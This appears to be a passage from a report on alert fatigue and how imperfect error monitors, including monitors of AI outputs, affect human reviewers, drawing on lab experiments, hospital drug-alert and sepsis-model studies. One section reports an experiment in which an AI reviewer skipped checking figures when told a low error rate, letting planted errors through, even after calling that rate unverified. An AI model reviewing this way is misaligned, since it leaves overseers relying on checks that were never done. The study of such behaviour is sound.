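Schuler tested 125 students, 25 at each of five yields between 18% and 67%. Over 100 trials their behaviour moved towards this strategy. The computer showed them after every trial whether they had been right, help that reviewers seldom get.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system also affects what people do when no alarm sounds. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting that there is no danger when no alarm sounds). This distinction suggests that false alarms should weaken compliance and missed dangers should weaken reliance. In Meyer's experiment, unlike Getty's, people did not make the best use of the warnings.

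Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group of eight had no alarm, and the other three groups each had a different one. Two of the alarms were right on only 60% of trials, and the students who used them knew which kind of mistake to expect.

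| Alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures with no alarm | Students' ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The students whose alarm often sounded falsely were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. The students whose alarm often missed failures differed from those with no alarm by too little to distinguish from chance. The two alarms had the same overall accuracy, so overall accuracy doesn't determine how much an alarm helps.

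False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But on trials with no alarm and no failure, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations, including that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the system as a whole. This effect matters most for workers who use every AI output and see flags on some of them, because reviewers who see only the flagged outputs never have to decide whether to trust an unflagged one.

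Most of the harm to responses came from delay and from mistakes on false alarms. After a real alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone system still reported 93% of the failures, compared with 96% for those with the perfect system. But they also reported a failure on 35% of the false alarms. If reviewers in the running example made the same mistakes, they would fix about 30 errors a day and wrongly change about 24 correct outputs. The rates won't carry over, because a ten-minute check is very different from a glance at a moving gauge. A team that measures its correction rate should still count the correct outputs that reviewers change.

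### The 70% rule and its weaknesses

The much-quoted rule that an imperfect aid stops helping when its accuracy falls below about 70% comes from Wickens and Dixon's review *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and gave each a positive score if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, a negative score if significantly worse, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

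Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes. In their 34 comparisons from 12 studies, each ten-point rise in accuracy went with an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. The fitted line crossed zero at 65% accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, the line would not have crossed zero.

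Accuracy here includes the cases that the aid correctly leaves unflagged, so the rule is almost useless for choosing a flag rate when errors are rare. In the running example, a monitor that never raised a flag would be 95% accurate. The actual monitor is 91% accurate with 100 flags, 83% with 200 and 64% with 400, so only the largest budget falls below the line. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software's accuracy was above their confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that had correctly triggered no warning, and below it when they left all of those pairs out.

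Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's yield and its benefit, so 70% is not a minimum yield either. Two of the studies they used illustrate this. In one, an aid with a yield of only 23% improved students' searches of an artificial display by 1.0 to 1.8 standard deviations. In the published version of the gauge experiment, the alarm with a 56% yield made performance more than two standard deviations worse.

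The two experiments differed in other ways that may explain the result. The search aid gave false alarms in a quarter of normal cases, and the students using it had no other task. The gauge alarm gave false alarms in four-fifths of normal cases, and the students using it also had to follow a target. A monitor with a yield of 23% might therefore help a reviewer who only checks flags but hinder a clinician who sees them while treating patients. Two studies aren't enough to separate the effect of the second task from that of the false alarms.

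### Rare errors and unmarked errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

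Reviewers of flagged outputs should benefit from the effect. Because about a third of the flagged outputs contain errors, these reviewers have more reason to keep looking than those who read outputs at random, and will probably recognise a larger share of the errors. But expecting errors may also lead them to see mistakes in correct outputs.

Larger budgets lose part of this benefit. Raising the budget from 100 flags to 400 lowers the yield from 32% to 11.5%, so the correction rate could fall even if reviewers had unlimited time and never tired. A higher cut-off would solve that problem, but rest breaks and extra staff wouldn't.

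The low-prevalence effect can also make a monitor look better than it is. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, a team has to check some unflagged outputs, and in the running example only 2% of those are wrong. Suppose the team checked all 900 and overlooked 30% of the errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did with the rarest tools. It would find about 13 of the 18 errors and estimate the monitor's catch rate at 71%, when it is 64%. The volunteers spent much less time on each image than a reviewer spends on an output, so reviewers could overlook a smaller or larger share of errors.

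Studies of mammogram readers have tested how well they find abnormalities that a computer fails to mark. In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, Zheng, Ganott and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms in five ways, one without computer prompts and four with them. The prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or two false marks per image. The most accurate prompts improved the radiologists' performance. As the prompts became less accurate, the radiologists performed worse and missed more of the unmarked abnormalities.

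The last result suggests a risk in highlighting doubtful passages within an output. A reviewer who sees three highlighted sentences in a patient summary may check those and skim the rest, and so could be more likely to miss an error in an unmarked sentence than if nothing were highlighted. If the monitor flags the whole summary instead, the reviewer has to search for the error, which takes longer but doesn't draw attention away from any part of the text.

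Zheng and colleagues could measure these effects because every radiologist read the same images under every condition, and the researchers knew which images contained an abnormality. But the set of cases was unrealistic. Most contained an abnormality, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

### Randomised trials of hospital alerts

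Randomised trials in hospitals can show whether clinicians respond to an alert and whether it improves patients' health. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested a pop-up alert for acute kidney injury at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021). Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook because it causes no symptoms. Software found 6,030 patients whose blood tests met the definition and assigned about half of them at random to the alert group. For these patients, the alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the record. It linked to a list of suitable tests, and a clinician who agreed or disagreed with it didn't see it again for 48 hours.

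The clinicians changed their behaviour slightly. They recorded the injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% of the others, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38% of the alert group and 35% of the others. But the patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or found that their injury had worsened, compared with 20.9% of the others.

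The same blood test both triggered the alert and defined the injury, so false alerts weren't the problem. Wilson and colleagues point out that doctors have no proven way to limit the damage, and that an alert might therefore prompt unnecessary or even harmful treatment. Similarly, even a perfect monitor may achieve little if reviewers can see that an AI output is wrong but have no reliable source for correcting it.

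Results varied by type of hospital. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 24.3% of the alert group had a bad outcome, compared with 16.3% of the others, and 15.6% died, compared with 8.6%. The four teaching hospitals had no such gap. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to split them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and they did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. The measured differences in care didn't appear to explain the deaths. The result is weak evidence that the alerts caused deaths, but it is a good reason to examine each site separately when a monitor goes into use.

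The trial assigned patients at random, and many clinicians could treat patients from both groups. A doctor who learned from the alerts to look for kidney injury might also find it in patients without alerts, and a doctor worn down by alerts might treat both groups worse. Comparing the two groups would miss both effects. A trial that flagged a random half of the AI's errors and gave both halves to the same reviewers would have the same problem. To find out whether flags tire people, a trial has to assign different reviewers, teams or periods to different flag rates.

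Other kidney-alert studies are slightly more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert combined with a set of recommended care steps in 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injuries, but patients' outcomes didn't improve.

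A more specific alert may do better. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) limited the alert to patients taking a drug that could worsen their kidney injury, which gave doctors something definite to do. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), doctors in the trial of more than 5,000 patients stopped the suspect drugs significantly more often, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. An error monitor could similarly name the doubtful figure and show the document it should match.

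Blocking an action changes people's behaviour much more than showing them a pop-up they can dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial their team published in 2010. At two Philadelphia hospitals, an alert stopped clinicians from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians who still wanted both drugs usually had to call the pharmacy. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

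The block stopped 194 orders, and in 57% of these cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and the corresponding figure was 13.5%. The ten-minute limit may have made the block look more effective than it was by comparison, since a pharmacist's call could easily have come after that and still changed the clinician's mind.

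The hospitals' ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the alert from the control group, but it ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group got a drug they needed late or not at all. Three waited one to three days, and the fourth, who was critically ill, did not get a preventive antibiotic. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the harm outweighed the benefit of preventing dangerous combinations, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

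An organisation faces a similar choice when it decides whether a flagged output can go out before someone approves it. Holding flagged outputs should raise the correction rate, but it also delays correct outputs, which raises the threshold probability, as in the queueing example. The case for holding them is strongest where errors do great harm and correct outputs can safely wait.

### From one session to months of alerts

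The Philadelphia clinicians responded best to the block in its first three months. Their response then declined steadily, but it was still better than the control group's at the end. Repetition of this alert probably doesn't explain the decline, because the 55 clinicians who triggered it saw it only three or four times each on average. They may have been tired of other alerts or learned to get around this one. Some of the decline could also be chance, because there were only about 30 blocked orders a month.

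A laboratory session is too short to show such a decline. The students in the gauge experiment worked for 40 minutes, in 80 trials of 30 seconds each. They earned bonuses for doing well, and half the trials contained a failure, ten times the base error rate in the running example. Each student's alarm was assigned at random, so the experiment shows clearly that false alarms caused the poor performance, but it can't show how a reviewer would treat the same alarm after six months.

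Reviewers may also get less feedback than the students in the gauge experiment, who saw the screen flash green or red after every trial and so quickly learned how reliable their alarm was. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag may never find out. Without feedback, reviewers might keep dismissing flags after the monitor has improved, or keep trusting it after it has got worse. Experience could help them, though, if they learn to recognise common kinds of false flag and dismiss those quickly and safely. Hospital records of overrides cover months and years, which the experiments do not, but they usually lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

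### Checking an AI's work: consultants and an AI reviewer

One experiment shows that professionals can miss an AI's mistakes when nothing flags them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses results from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because the language model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Those who also received an overview of how to write prompts took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time.

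These figures suggest that a monitor would have had many mistakes to catch, but they don't show whether the consultants would have acted on its flags. Lijo adds that the consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment where a wrong answer did no real harm. A flag would be more useful if the problem was too much trust than if it was too little reason to check.

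Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that another model had written, each with nine figures from company filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes and be worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5%.

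Lijo first told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always checked every figure. Across all the rates, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. Partial checks would have had some value, because a single lookup was enough to catch about a third of the planted errors.

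In the next test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. With the lower rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the correct rate for the same briefs, none did. By the time values in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and led to 135 minutes of harm.

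The reviewer's behaviour resembles the threshold rule for people, but it isn't evidence of how people behave. The reviewer was a single AI model that followed costs written into its instructions, had no other work and could not get tired. The test had only 40 briefs in each condition. The result is most relevant to organisations that use an AI to check outputs. If such a reviewer is told that the AI it checks has an overall error rate of 5%, but receives a queue in which 32% of outputs are wrong, it may check far too little.

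When Lijo told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the other model's track record as unverified, 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a figure that exposed it. Requiring a minimum number of lookups would therefore probably work better than telling the reviewer to be careful.

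## Observation: how clinicians respond to alerts in working hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it without doing what it suggests. Hospitals log these responses, so researchers can study millions of them, but they can seldom tell from the logs whether the doctor was right.

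### How often clinicians override alerts

The best-known figures come from a 2006 review of 17 papers by van der Sijs and her colleagues, reprinted in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). Clinicians in the reviewed studies overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The main exception was warnings of a serious overdose, of which they overrode 27%. Van der Sijs began her research after doctors at the Rotterdam hospital where she worked admitted that they often dismissed alerts without reading them.

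Later figures are similar. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found average override rates from 46% to 96% in 23 studies (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). At a large hospital in Seoul, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) counted 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors, who overrode 62% of them (*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*). The Seoul alerts appear as a line of text under the order without interrupting the doctor, who overrides an alert by leaving the order as it is.

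### When an override is the right decision

A low yield would produce a high override rate even with perfect reviewers. In the running example, a reviewer who recognised every error would still find nothing to fix in 68% of 100 flags, 80% of 200 flags and 88.5% of 400 flags. If a log counted every unchanged output as an override, this reviewer would look worse as the budget grew.

Finding out how many overrides were mistakes requires reviewing the cases. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors and nurses read patients' charts and judged whether each override was appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. Two studies of dose alerts in intensive care had almost the same override rate, 93% and 97%, but reviewers approved 89% of the overrides in the first and 44% in the second. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 10% of all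 dose alerts in the first study and 54% in the second.

Reviewers' judgments of overrides also vary with the type of alert. In another intensive care study, reviewers approved 83% of overrides of allergy alerts and none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts. A single override rate for the whole hospital would not show that difference.

A doctor can override an alert and still make use of it, for example by keeping the drug but ordering a blood test. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had already tolerated the drug. These stated reasons aren't wholly reliable. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said that nobody had taught them how to respond to alerts, "so you just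 choose something that makes sense".

Most overrides do no harm. Van der Sijs lists three studies in which patients had an adverse event after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the research teams also judged which of those events a different decision would have prevented. One team found such events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. Even at 0.8%, a clinician who overrode 1,000 alerts a year would see eight preventable adverse events among their patients.

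### Two explanations for alert fatigue

Doctors often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers two processes. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call them cognitive overload and desensitization. Overloaded clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, so they miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. Clinicians become desensitized when they see the same alert so often that they stop responding to it. A hospital could treat overload by cutting useless alerts or reducing clinicians' other work, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

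Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of both in the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York, from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. That rate had little room to fall, so the results for reminders are clearer.

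The table compares clinicians below and above the median on each measure. The last column gives the difference in acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the other measures.

| Measure for each clinician | Reminders accepted, below median | Reminders accepted, above median | Adjusted difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 30% lower for each further reminder |
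| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 10% lower for each five percentage points |
| Patients' number of other illnesses | 23.5% | 18.9% | Lower, but could be chance |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | None |
| Drug alerts per visit | 19.8% | 22.7% | 91% higher for each further alert |

The 30% is a relative difference, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 14%, and its 95% confidence interval is 18% to 40%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the work and the share of useless alerts matter more than the amount of work.

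Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit that account well. Drug alerts also take up attention, so overload should have made these clinicians accept fewer. The researchers suggest that something they didn't measure, such as how many patients take several drugs, may explain the result.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeats as a practical way to reduce overrides. An error monitor could cut repeats by recording which outputs a reviewer has already cleared.

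Clinicians showed no sign of desensitization to six reminders introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. This was probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season.

Other records do show a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Seoul, the override rate began to climb more steeply a year after the new system started, and doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But alerts also became more frequent at about the same time, so the increase could be due to time, volume or both. Doctors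 may also have learned by then which alerts they could safely ignore.

The New York clinicians may have been past the point where a decline would show. Their organisation had used the same record system since 2003, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians already saw so many alerts that further effects might be hard to detect.

Newton and colleagues heard about both processes, and about some quick dismissals that didn't involve fatigue. Several doctors said they could recognise an alert by its title or colour and deal with it at a glance, and some found such alerts useful as prompts. Others felt fatigued by alerts that took a lot of effort to understand. A few had become more careful after making a mistake, then slipped back into clicking automatically. An observer timing their clicks could therefore mistake an experienced doctor for a fatigued one, and miss fatigue in a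 doctor who reads every alert.

### Why these records don't give a fatigue curve

Ancker's study compared different clinicians, not the same clinician with more and fewer reminders, so it doesn't establish that additional reminders cause lower acceptance. If they do, the result is a strong argument for small flag budgets. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them would accept 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician would act on fewer reminders in total.

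Low acceptance may lead to more reminders, rather than the reverse, because an ignored reminder can come back. Imagine two clinicians who each have ten patients due for a vaccine, and each patient visits three times. The first clinician accepts every reminder at the first visit and sees ten in all, while the second never accepts one and sees 30. Even without fatigue, the second clinician has more reminders per visit, more repeats and a lower acceptance rate.

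Extra alerts may also be less useful. In the running example, a tireless reviewer who fixed every flagged error would act on 32% of 100 flags but only 20% of 200. That is a relative fall of 37.5%, larger than the difference Ancker and colleagues found. The share of flags that people act on therefore can't be used as a measure of the correction rate.

Van der Sijs and her colleagues compared studies and found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate. Clinicians overrode 90% of alerts at a hospital with 36 alerts per 100 orders, and 68% and 78% at two hospitals with 11 per 100. But they overrode only 55% in a group of clinics with 30 per 100, and 94% in another group with 14 per 100. Ancker and colleagues cite a later study of drug-interaction alerts that also found no correlation.

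These comparisons have the same weakness, so they don't show that a high volume of alerts is harmless. Hospitals that raise many alerts may have chosen them better than hospitals that raise few. That difference in quality could hide an effect of volume, just as the opposite difference could create the appearance of one.

Evidence about wrong overrides would be more useful, and Ancker and colleagues cite one small study in which experts reviewed charts to find drug-interaction alerts that clinicians should not have overridden. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. The study couldn't rule out other differences between screens with many alerts and screens with few, but its outcome is much closer to the correction rate than the overall override rate is. In a trial of public health messages outside hospital record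 systems, each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that people remembered a message's content.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

Removing alerts should be a better test, because the same people work before and after the change. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

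The fall doesn't prove that pharmacists paid more attention to what remained. Suppose they received 1,000 alerts, overrode 930 and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that pharmacists always overrode, they would still accept 70 of the other 500, and the override rate would be exactly 86%. Nobody's response to any alert would have changed. To detect a real improvement, a hospital would have to follow the same kinds of alert before and after the removal. (Saving people from 500 useless interruptions is still a benefit.)

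Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital, and a quarter replied. Of those who prescribed drugs, 76% found the alerts useful and 81% thought there were too many. Fifty-five percent said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. People annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to answer, so the last two figures could be higher than they would be for the whole staff.

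The hospital then removed two kinds of alert that together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One told doctors that they were prescribing a "powerful drug", without asking them to do anything. The other warned that a prescription with seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment, under a government policy against overprescribing. The hospital did not remove the alert that doctors had ranked as most troublesome, which was about prescriptions entered too late for a pharmacist to check.

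Takizawa and colleagues compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the removal. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not jump and then fell slightly. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so that alert may have been discouraging a few long prescriptions despite its unpopularity. The researchers saw no patient harm linked to the removal, though two years of prescribing totals are unlikely to reveal rare harm. The dates are also puzzling, because the researchers place the removal in January 2022, but the survey that supposedly prompted it ran in February.

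The study shows that a hospital can remove thousands of interruptions with little apparent harm. It didn't measure how doctors responded to the remaining alerts, so we don't know whether they read them more carefully. A review team that lowers its flag budget could check this by comparing the correction rate for the highest-scoring flags before and after the change, since reviewers would receive those flags under both budgets.

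Choosing which alerts to remove is hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden drug-interaction alerts and found limited opportunities to turn them off safely across the whole hospital. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist may be new information to a surgeon. In another of her studies, adding a seriousness level to the text of each alert left doctors better informed but also made them override alerts more often.

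### How quickly nurses answer bedside alarms

For bedside alarms, researchers can also use a camera to record when someone arrives. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for 2,369 hours. The monitors raised 5,967 critical alarms, or about five an hour for a nurse looking after two such babies. Every alarm also went to the nurses' handheld devices.

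The hospital classes these alarms as critical. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of them. For the rest, a nurse came in within 90 seconds only 26% of the time, and those who came took a median of 55 seconds. The low response rate may partly reflect how short many alarms were. Half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common kind, ended within ten seconds, before most nurses could have reached the door.

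The nurses also chose which alarms to answer. They responded more often to alarms for a slow heartbeat than to alarms for low oxygen, more often when an alarm lasted longer, and faster when a baby was unstable. In a survey, they said they looked at their devices and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go. They didn't feel they received more alarms than they could handle in a shift.

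Joshi and colleagues didn't test whether more alarms led to slower responses, and ten babies are too few to show a pattern. The baby with the fewest alarms had the lowest response rate, 8%, and the baby with the most had 12%. An error monitor's reviewers also have less reason to wait than these clinicians, because a baby's oxygen level often recovers by itself, but a wrong dose in a patient summary stays there until someone corrects it.

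### Sepsis warnings and the cost of a low yield

Drug alerts follow fixed rules. Software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, works more like an AI error monitor because it uses a score and a cut-off. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which also sells them their record software. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

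Most of the patients with sepsis that the model caught were already getting treatment. It identified 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, so clinicians would have had to investigate alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find one patient whose care the alert might have improved. When an AI's users would notice some errors on their own, a review team faces the same question of how many flags it must check to find one error the users would have missed.

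Epic objected to the researchers' cut-off of 6. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher cut-off would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic itself recommended the cut-off of 6, which the study used in a later test at two emergency departments in Houston.

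In Houston the model raised alerts in about 5% of 145,885 visits. The yield was 31% when an alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis at any time during the stay, and 7.6% when sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert. The gap arose partly because many alerts came too late. In half of the stays with both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis started first, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A vendor could truthfully report either yield, but the lower one counts only alerts that gave doctors a chance to act early.

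Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Each system had first tuned the model to its own patients. The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The table shows its results with the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The share of encounters flagged is calculated from the other rates in the study.

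| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Encounters flagged | Yield per encounter | Scores above the cut-off per sepsis case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 19% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 15% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 8% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 5% | 20% | 43 |

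Catching the same share of cases required flagging almost four times as many encounters at Michigan as at MetroHealth. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its yield was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Cut-off scores ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected or raise far more alerts than its staff could handle.

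The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the developer advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the model caught a smaller share of all sepsis cases than the reported 60%.

### How the counting unit changes the burden

The last two columns of the table describe the same alerts, but the burden looks much heavier when each score counts separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using data from 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was running silently there, so its warnings couldn't affect care.

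The study first counted each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It then counted again hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | Counted by stay | Counted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
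| Yield | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |

An invented example shows how yield can fall so far when the model and its cut-off stay the same. Suppose the model scores patients every hour and flags ten of them, two of whom develop sepsis. The yield per patient is 20%. Now suppose each of those two scored above the cut-off at two checks before sepsis began, and each of the other eight did so at 12 checks. Four of the 100 high scores are then correct, so the yield per high score is 4%.

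Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay also makes the model look better than it is. It leaves out false warnings that patients with sepsis had received earlier in their stay. Which scores are counted also depends on what happened later, but clinicians have to respond without knowing when, or whether, sepsis will begin.

Counting by score can exaggerate the work, however. A nurse who has just examined a patient doesn't need to start again because the score is still high 15 minutes later. Healthcare managers need to know how many times the system will ask someone to act, which depends on how it handles repeats. For the first version of the model, Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one sepsis case if the system alerted once per patient. If they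 re-evaluated patients at every alert, to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109. (The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives eight instead of 15, which agrees with the 12% yield.)

Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially but the yield stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. An early alert, which counts as false if sepsis is more than eight hours away, can suppress a later, well-timed one. The early alert might still have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely, but the AUROC doesn't measure that benefit.

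An error monitor that scores each finished output once avoids most of this problem. The problem would return if the monitor rescored a patient summary after every edit or checked each sentence separately. Before comparing yields from two vendors, a buyer should find out whether one doubtful document could count as one flag or 20.

### Nurses who screen alerts before the ward sees them

At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, the Advance Alert Monitor scans the records of hospital patients every hour for signs that they may deteriorate. The alerts go to specially trained nurses off-site, who review the records and decide what to pass on. Kaiser Permanente (2020) explains that this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. When a case needs action, a rapid-response team at the hospital can step in.

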